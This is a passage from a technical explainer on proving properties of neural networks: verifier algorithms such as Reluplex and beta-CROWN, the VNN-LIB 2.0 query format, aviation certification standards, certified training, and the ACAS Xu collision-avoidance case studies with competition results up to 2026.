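| Throughput | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% |
| Choosing a radio beam | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% |

The last column shows what Jin and colleagues call recall. It leaves out covered examples that break a rule, so it slightly understates how much the people's rules covered.

The human rules did not cover most situations, but they were right more often than the learned ones. More than a quarter of the throughput examples broke the learned rules, so a network that always followed those rules would often be wrong, and for the radio beams it would be wrong more often than right.

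Jin and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for each rule, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 50,000 examples, the true accuracy should be at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. But they count an example outside a rule's box as a success for that rule. A rule whose box contains 1% of the examples, and which is wrong about all of them, would still score 99%. This is how every rule for the radio beams could pass their check of the guarantee despite being wrong for most examples. The inequality also assumes that someone fixed the rule before seeing the data, but AutoSpec calculates the guarantee from the same data that produced the rules. Jin and colleagues warn that the guarantee may no longer hold after a distribution shift.

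Learned rules can still help engineers find faults. When the team checked a small throughput network against them, the verifier found a case where past throughput had risen steadily and the network predicted a sharp drop. An engineer can then decide whether the rule or the network is wrong. However, a rule learned from the training data will probably contain any error that runs through all of those data, whereas a rule that an engineer derives from physics can expose it.

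### A language for properties

Until recently, verifiers could not accept many of these properties, even when engineers knew how to state them. The usual format, VNN-LIB 1.0, allowed only one network, with one input list and one output list. To check monotonicity, users had to merge two copies of a network into one larger file. The network in the taxiing benchmark needed extra connections to carry the inputs through to the output, because the property itself could not relate the two. In both cases, the verified network differed slightly from the one that would go into service.

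Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a replacement with a precise grammar and meaning. Apart from a line with the version number, a query about the turn limiter's monotonicity could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
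(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query declares the network twice and describes a counterexample, a request X that is no larger than U but gives a larger output. No such pair exists for the trained limiter with the weight of −0.99. The network is monotonic even though it breaks the limit, so engineers who checked only for monotonicity would miss the fault.

A query can now involve different networks as well as several copies of one network. This provides a standard way to express the specification networks of Xie and colleagues, who had to modify a verifier to use them. Users can also refer to values in hidden layers, as activation patterns require. A query can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, which lets the verifier reuse some of its work.

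The new version also makes users choose a number type. Computers round the numbers in a network at every step, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact, so a proof may not hold for the program that actually runs. A user who writes "real" in the query allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that this may make the result wrong.

The 2026 competition adopted the VNN-LIB 2.0 format quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format, although some tools used the old version when they could not parse something in the new one. Four other benchmarks were available only in the new format, including one on monotonicity and one that compares networks with the same structure.

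The only arithmetic operations in VNN-LIB 2.0 are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so anyone writing a property that needs a sine has to build the sine into a network. VNN-LIB 2.0 also cannot express requirements about probabilities, such as equal approval rates for two groups of applicants. The network files use a format called ONNX, which has no formal definition of what each operation computes. A working group has been writing one for part of the format since 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date.

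### What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation authorities such as EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration require manufacturers to show that their equipment is safe. For software, they accept compliance with DO-178C as one way to show this. DO-178C does not require a mathematical proof at any level. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

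DO-333 sets conditions on the use of formal methods. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, which is hard to establish for a network stored in a file format without a formal definition. Engineers must justify their assumptions. The method must also be *sound*, which means that it never declares a false property proved, and a verifier that ignores rounding does not clearly meet this condition.

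Manufacturers who use proofs instead of measuring test coverage must also show that their requirements are complete. The turn limiter's three properties would be complete, because they determine every output. Local robustness around 10,000 labelled pictures would be incomplete as a requirement, because it doesn't constrain the network's output for pictures outside those neighbourhoods. Under DO-333, a manufacturer could therefore get credit for proving individual properties of a perception network, but could not replace testing as a whole with proof.

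In an April 2023 report called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), EASA and Collins Aerospace explored proof for a more suitable kind of network, using one that predicts remaining useful life as their example. Its inputs come from sensors, so engineers can use their knowledge of wear to set requirements, such as that signs of greater damage should not lengthen the predicted life. They can also justify a value for ε. If a sensor is accurate to within 5%, the estimate should not change much when a reading changes by 5%. Engineers have no comparable basis for deciding how much each pixel of a street scene might change.

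In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to verify that a trained model is stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robust in adverse conditions. EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to do this. The guidance is not binding, and EASA has so far only proposed binding rules.

Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is a methodology, so a company that follows it still has to decide which disturbances matter and how large they may be.

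In aviation, a joint committee set up in 2019 by two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, wrote the draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why developers of AI could not reliably use the existing standards. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, a presentation from SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's page at EUROCAE lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

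The consultation notice calls ED-324 a "process standard". Such standards govern how developers plan, carry out and document their work, and leave the requirements for each product to the manufacturer. A company that wants credit for a proof will therefore have to propose the properties to prove and convince the authority that they are the right ones. The committee's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, has experience of this problem as the inventor of the fuel-gauge method.

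## How does a verifier prove something about a network?

A verifier can prove that no counterexample exists among infinitely many inputs, using only the network's weights.

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 0.4, the neurons output 0.4 and 0, so y = 0.4. For x = −0.4, they output 0 and 0.4, and y is again 0.4. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. A person can see that this network drops the sign of x, so y never exceeds 1. Nobody has that kind of insight into a network with thousands of neurons, so a verifier needs a method that doesn't depend on it.

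### Calculating with ranges

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which runs the network on a range of numbers instead of a single number. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre and its radius. For each neuron,

new centre = sum of (weight × centre) + bias

new radius = sum of (|weight| × radius)

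The ReLU then acts on both ends of the resulting range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x has centre 0 and radius 1, so multiplying it by either weight, 1 or −1, gives a range from −1 to 1. The ReLUs turn each range into one from 0 to 1. The output neuron adds these two ranges, so y lies between 0 and 2. The property requires y to be at most 1.5, so these bounds neither prove nor disprove it.

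An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The range for each neuron is exact, but adding the ranges does not account for both neurons depending on the same x. Zakrzewski's formula for the steepness of a network gave bounds that were too wide for a similar reason. In a deep network, the excess tends to build up from layer to layer.

A more precise method keeps track of x by using straight lines as bounds. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The ReLU is 0 at l and u at u, and the line through those two points never falls below it in between:

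ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, which gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

If the lower bound l on a neuron's input is at least 0, the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and if the upper bound u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. The verifier needs no approximation in either case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the remaining neurons, whose input can have either sign, "unstable".

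Lower bounds work in a similar way, but the verifier can choose among several. For an unstable neuron, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every α from 0 to 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≥ −0.5. With α = 1 for ReLU(x) and α = 0 for ReLU(−x), the result is y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With α = 0.5 for both, x cancels again and y ≥ 0. A program can improve the α values step by step with the same kind of procedure that trains networks. If it stops too early, the bound may be too weak to prove the property, but it is still correct because every α from 0 to 1 gives a true bound.

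For deeper networks, a method called CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs in each layer with lines until the bound contains only the inputs and constants. The worst case is then as easy to find as it was for the score 2a − b of the two-pixel image.

Albarghouthi's textbook calls methods of this kind *abstraction-based* and contrasts them with *constraint-based* methods, which turn the network and the property into a system of equations and inequalities and then try to solve it.

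### Reluplex

Such a system is hard to solve because the ReLU follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The obvious remedy is to treat the two cases separately. If x ≥ 0 in the example, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. Each case involves only linear formulas, and the two cases together prove the property.

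However, n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations of "on" and "off". Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, therefore splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary.

Simplex, the algorithm for linear inequalities that Reluplex extends, starts from values that may violate some of the inequalities and corrects them one at a time. If a value lies outside its limits and no change to the other values can bring it back, the inequalities have no solution.

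Reluplex handles ReLUs by representing each neuron with two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allowing their values to violate the ReLU function. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two-neuron network. They look for an x from 0 to 1 that gives an output from 0.5 to 1, which would be a counterexample to the claim that the output is always below 0.5.

If a and b are the neurons' inputs and A and B their outputs, the rules are a = x, b = −x, A = ReLU(a), B = ReLU(b) and y = A + B. With some bookkeeping left out, the search goes as follows.

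| Change | x | a | A | b | B | y | Rule still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = A + B |
| Raise A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A = ReLU(a) |
| Raise a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b = −x |
| Lower b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The counterexample is x = 0.5, and Reluplex found it without splitting into cases.

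To prove that y ≤ 1.5 for x from −1 to 1, Reluplex has to show that y > 1.5 is impossible, which it can do by tightening the limits on each variable. Neither A nor B can exceed 1, so if their sum is above 1.5, each must be above 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output passes its input through unchanged, so x and −x would both have to be above 0.5, which is impossible. Reluplex again needs no split.

In harder problems, repairing one rule may keep breaking another. Katz and colleagues let Reluplex split a ReLU after five attempts to repair it. The verifier then searches for a solution with the neuron assumed to be on, and does the same with it assumed to be off. Each assumption tightens other limits, which may fix further neurons as on or off. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it also identifies the assumption responsible,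 so that it can undo several splits at once.

Postponing splits made solving much faster. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver, answered three in about a second each but did not finish the other five within four hours. According to its logs, it avoided splitting on the three it answered but had to split on the other five.

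### Branch and bound

Bounds are fast but sometimes too weak, while splitting gives exact answers but may take far too long. Most modern verifiers combine the two, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). The combination is called *branch and bound*. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

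1. Take a subproblem from the list and calculate bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the property for this subproblem, discard it.
3. If a counterexample turns up, stop, because the property is false.
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two and put both parts on the list.

Once the list of subproblems is empty, the verifier has proved the property. It can split a subproblem by dividing the range of an input or by fixing one neuron as on or off.

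The two-neuron example doesn't need this, because linear bounds already prove its property, but the turn limiter does. Its output is ReLU(r + 3) − ReLU(r − 3) − 3, and it must not exceed 3. For requests r from −10 to 10, the upper line for ReLU(r + 3) is 0.65(r + 10). The best lower line for ReLU(r − 3) turns out to be 0.65(r − 3). The bound is therefore

0.65(r + 10) − 0.65(r − 3) − 3 = 5.45

This is too high to prove the limit, so the verifier splits on whether ReLU(r − 3) is on. If r ≥ 3, both neurons are on and the output is (r + 3) − (r − 3) − 3 = 3. If r < 3, ReLU(r − 3) is 0 and ReLU(r + 3) is below 6, so the output is below 3. The limit holds in both cases, so the verifier doesn't need to split again.

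The same split shows the fault in the trained limiter. When r ≥ 3, its output is (r + 3) − 0.99(r − 3) − 3 = 0.01r + 2.97, which exceeds 3 whenever r > 3. The verifier can report any such request as a counterexample.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines the methods described so far. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines. The β solves a problem that arises after a split. In the two-neuron network, suppose the verifier has fixed ReLU(x) as on and uses α = 0 for ReLU(−x), so the lower bound is y ≥ x. Plain bound propagation uses the worst x in the original range and gives y ≥ −1, although x can't be negative in this branch.

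Beta-CROWN subtracts βx from the bound, where β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this branch, the subtraction can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid. With β = 1, it becomes y ≥ x − x = 0, which is exact. A condition on a single input would be easy to handle without β, by narrowing the input range. But most conditions in a large network concern neurons deep inside, whose inputs depend on thousands of pixels.

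Bound propagation also suits graphics processors, which can work on many subproblems in parallel. Wang and colleagues compared their verifier, Beta-CROWN, with an older one, BaBSR, which solves an optimisation problem with a conventional solver for each branch. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, BaBSR examined about 1,000 branches per property and took 2,368 seconds on average. Beta-CROWN examined about 208,000 branches per property in an average of 118 seconds. BaBSR failed to finish 36% of the properties within an hour, compared with 3% for Beta-CROWN.

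Which neuron the verifier splits also matters, because a good split may settle both halves at once, while a bad one only doubles the work. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let a verifier try several splits before choosing one. This takes extra time at each step, but with it two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou (a successor to Reluplex), solved up to 57% more problems.

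Ladner and colleagues report that the current version of α,β-CROWN also includes *cutting planes*, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and methods for splitting on functions other than the ReLU. For smaller networks, the program can also tighten the limits on each neuron and then pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Ideally, a sound verifier is also *complete*, which means it settles every property it accepts, given enough time. Neither quality is much use without the other. A program that always returned "don't know" would be sound, because it would never declare anything proved, while one that declared every property proved would settle everything, but often wrongly. *Verifying Robustness* (2024), a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, describes a verifier that is neither sound nor complete as "random guessing".

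Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are both sound but incomplete. Interval arithmetic gives only the useless bound y ≤ 2, and linear bounds can't prove the turn limiter's limit without splitting.

Reluplex and Beta-CROWN with branch and bound are sound and complete for ReLU networks if the computer calculates exactly. Each split fixes one ReLU as on or off, which removes one source of approximation. Once every ReLU is fixed, only linear formulas remain, and the verifier can solve those exactly.

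Wang and colleagues point out that adding splits to CROWN is not enough to make it complete, because some combinations of splits are impossible and CROWN can't always detect them. In the turn limiter, for example, ReLU(r + 3) can't be off while ReLU(r − 3) is on, since r would have to be below −3 and at least 3. A verifier that doesn't detect this might run forever without finding a proof for that combination, even though no input can produce it.

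The β terms also solve this problem. For this combination, they add β(r + 3) − β(r − 3) = 6β to the lower bound. The verifier can raise the bound without limit by increasing β, which is possible only if the branch contains no inputs.

In practice, engineers set a time limit. A complete verifier that reaches the limit returns no answer, just as an incomplete one might. The bounds it has calculated by then may still be useful, because they are valid.

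### Why the worst case is so hard

Faster computers and better choices of splits help, but probably no verifier can be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) fixed gaps in the original proof. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, in this case by running the network on a proposed counterexample. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

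The proof shows that a network can encode a kind of logic puzzle that is already known to be NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange use this example, in which each variable is either true or false:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

The puzzle is to find values that make all three brackets true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not X" as 1 − X. For a bracket with three terms p, q and s, it can compute

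1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − s)

The result for each bracket is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output neuron adds up these results. If X0, X1 and X2 are true and X3 is false, the sum is 3, so these values solve the puzzle. Someone can therefore ask a verifier to prove that the sum never reaches 3, and any counterexample is a solution.

Network inputs can also be fractions, and these would ruin the encoding. If every variable were ½, the terms in each bracket would add up to 1.5 and every bracket would count as true, even in a puzzle with no solution. The network therefore needs a part that checks each input:

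ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½

This is the two-neuron network again, with its input and output shifted by ½. It equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so the property can require it to be 0 for every variable. Katz and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which also allowed x to be ½. Sälzer and Lange repaired this gap and others.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification remains just as hard even when a network has only one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. Zakrzewski's grid was limited by the number of inputs, whereas these methods are limited mainly by the number of ReLUs.

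NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a network trained to avoid collisions is unlikely to contain a hard logic puzzle. According to the Pennsylvania slides, solvers for such puzzles now handle thousands of variables, even though the problem is NP-complete. Reluplex likewise needed far fewer cases than the theoretical maximum. For the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested on the 300-neuron networks, it typically had between 20 and 70 splits in force at once. But nobody can tell by looking at a network how long a particular proof will take.

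### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For example, ReLU(x) and 3ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x) are always equal. For x from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 0 to 1 for the first expression, but a range of −2 to 3 for the second, because it doesn't account for the cancellation between the two terms.

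Gowal and colleagues trained networks for which interval arithmetic gives tight bounds. Their method is called *interval bound propagation*, or IBP. For each training picture, it calculates the range of possible scores for every class when each pixel may change by up to ε. It then assumes the worst, giving the correct class its lowest score and every other class its highest. If the range for "cat" is 2 to 4 and the range for "dog" is 1 to 3, a picture of a cat gets the scores 2 and 3 and counts as misclassified, even if no permitted change would really fool the network. Training reduces a mixture of two errors:

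κ × (ordinary error) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case error)

The developers start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually shift towards the worst case. Without a gradual increase in ε, training works poorly.

The networks adapted well to the crude method. For handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic alone could not rule out errors on 8.21% of the test pictures. An exact solver, with ten minutes per picture, reduced this only to 8.05%. Interval bounds are usually far too loose to prove anything useful about networks trained in the ordinary way.

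Training with IBP makes a network less accurate on unchanged pictures. For the digits, the test error rose only from 0.65% to 1.06% with Gowal and colleagues' settings for ε = 0.1. But on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it rose from 48.84% to 84.04%, even though ε was only 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. The IBP network provided guarantees for some of these pictures but misclassified most of them. Adversarial training raised the error only to 51.52%, but provided no proof.

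Training with tighter bounds has generally given worse results than IBP, although tighter bounds might be expected to help. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite research that attributes this to the training process. Tighter bounds can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes it hard for gradient descent to find good weights.

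Newer methods instead mix IBP with adversarial training. Adversarial examples underestimate the worst-case error, because a stronger attack might exist, while intervals overestimate it. A mixture can give a closer estimate, and the network usually loses less accuracy. Melis and colleagues also train the network to imitate a second network already trained adversarially. The error these methods minimise is no longer a guaranteed upper limit, but this doesn't weaken the final proof, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

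Progress has been slower than published results suggested. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave older and newer methods the same amount of automatic tuning. The newer methods were clearly better for small changes to the pictures, but only marginally better than the original IBP for larger changes. They also note that researchers commonly use the test set to help choose their training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate pictures to choose the settings, the results were consistently worse. A proof about a given picture holds however the settings were chosen, but the share of new pictures for which a proof will succeed has to be estimated statistically, using a test set that played no part in that choice.

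### A probabilistic alternative

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer, without analysing the weights. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the probability of the most common answer is at least p, then no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the safe distance is about 0.5. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which credits the formula to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, notes that it works for any classifier, so the number of ReLUs doesn't matter. But developers have to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence, such as 99.9%.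 It also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that the method usually takes tens of thousands of runs per input and often requires training with noise, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

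## What has been proved about real networks?

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers have proved many properties of these networks, but they have also found situations in which an aircraft that follows the networks' advice collides with another. The networks remain among the most popular test cases for verifiers.

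### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of a new Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it outputs one of five *advisories* for the aircraft carrying it, the *ownship*. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are left and right turns, each either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

Developers first trained a single network to imitate the system's original lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. They then replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to get answers faster. Together, the smaller networks need less than 3 megabytes.

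Each of the 45 networks covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has about 13,000 weights and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network gives each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

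Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not think this was enough to rule out faults between the tested points. Suppose each encounter runs a network 100 times, and all 150 million runs go to the same network. If these runs were spread evenly over the network's five inputs, they would form a grid with only about 43 values per input, and neighbouring values for distance would be more than 1,400 feet apart.

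### The results of 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. The times below are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Situation | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
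| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 |
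| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved | 5.5 |

Of 171 checks, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5. The successful checks took about ten days of computing.

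The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already revealed this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn for all 36. They may therefore advise another turn even when the intruder is far away and slow. In this case, the counterexamples were useful because they exposed a mistake in the specification. But engineers who drop a requirement after a network breaks it could excuse a real fault in the same way, so they need a reason that does not depend on the network.

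Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any input could alter the advisory. At the other two, the largest safe change was between 0.025 and 0.05. The time needed for verification depended heavily on the size of the changes considered. For one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

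### The same networks in 2026

The annual verification competition includes all ten properties and checks the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three verifiers settled all 186 within that limit, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

The published results are not labelled by property, but their order fits the numbering of the properties. If they are in that order, the verifier PyRAT proved property 1 in under 3 seconds for each network, excluding start-up time. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours for each of its 41 proofs. PyRAT also used a graphics processor, so the improvement is not all due to better algorithms.

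Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false. Years later, the verifier α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample in which the network advises a strong turn although the aircraft are well separated in altitude. An engineer should therefore treat a timeout as a possible fault, even if a good verifier has searched for a long time.

### Why proved properties did not make the system safe

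Each of the ten properties restricts the output of a single run of one network. None is about collisions, which depend on a long series of advisories and on how the ownship moves after each one.

Property 3 shows how little a single run can guarantee. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and almost head-on, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or faster. If they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 feet of each other in at most about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by only 2 degrees. The networks correctly advise a turn, but far too late to help, and the property does not require earlier advice.

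The property also covers only about one forty-millionth of the conditions for which the system was designed, calculated by multiplying the shares of the five input ranges that it includes. Properties 6 and 7 cover much more, but they only forbid unnecessary turns.

Katz and colleagues had suggested, as a next step, checking whether the advisories prevent collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the full range of speeds and directions. They analysed the *closed loop*, in which a network outputs an advisory, the ownship follows it for one second, and the new positions become the next inputs.

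The analysis makes assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight ahead at a constant speed. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. The aircraft are counted as colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left.

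Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With rounded inputs, the networks behave like a large table again, and a program can find out what they advise by running them. The program then works backwards:

1. It divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups.
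2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It keeps only the positions for which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no positions remain, in which case this group of collisions cannot happen, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be at a valid starting point.

If the program reaches a starting point, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they repeat the search with finer steps.

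They had set out to prove that the system was safe, but they found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one collision, the ownship is slow and the intruder is fast. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this.

In another, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then turns the ownship back into that path and the two collide, which would not have happened without the system.

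In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle to it jumps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Property 6 requires the same advice on both sides of the jump, but only for intruders at least 12,000 feet away that are flying in almost the opposite direction to the ownship.

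These results refute the idea that proving a set of sensible properties guarantees a safe aircraft. They do not mean that ACAS Xu makes flying more dangerous overall. Developers usually judge such a system by how much it reduces the number of collisions, and a system can do well by that measure even if it occasionally causes one. The networks were also an early prototype, and we cannot tell from the collisions alone whether the original table had the same faults.

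Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of conditions. Under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs is safe if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It covers only positions at one-second intervals and does not apply to the original networks without rounding. At 964 feet per second, just below the proved range, they found a collision in the original system.

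They also compared their search with random simulation. In level flight, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. Even 150 million simulations of this second kind produced no collision in which the ownship flew faster than 343 feet per second. An engineer who relied on these simulations might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

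### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Like Zakrzewski's grid of test points, Bak and Tran's method is practical only for networks with few inputs, though these networks can be any size. The verifiers in the competition calculate with the weights instead, so they can also handle networks that take images as input.

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks in 24 groups, or *benchmarks*. A verifier gets 10 points for each correct answer and none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

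| Verifier | Score | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) |

These percentages are a poor guide to networks in general, because the proposers of a benchmark decide how hard it is. Some proposers removed every property that a simple method could prove, while others left easy ones in. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that tries an attack and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the checks.

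Vibecheck is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, the co-author of the closed-loop study, created it in two months with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs programs, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The top three in the previous year's competition were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

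Vibecheck came second in both tracks, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it in the main track. It had the advantage of published methods, including the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, whereas the α,β-CROWN team had spent several years developing many of its own. Still, AI can now do most of the programming for a leading verifier, work that used to require a specialised research group. Bak and Wehbe think one part, a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, may be new.

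A network's size is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
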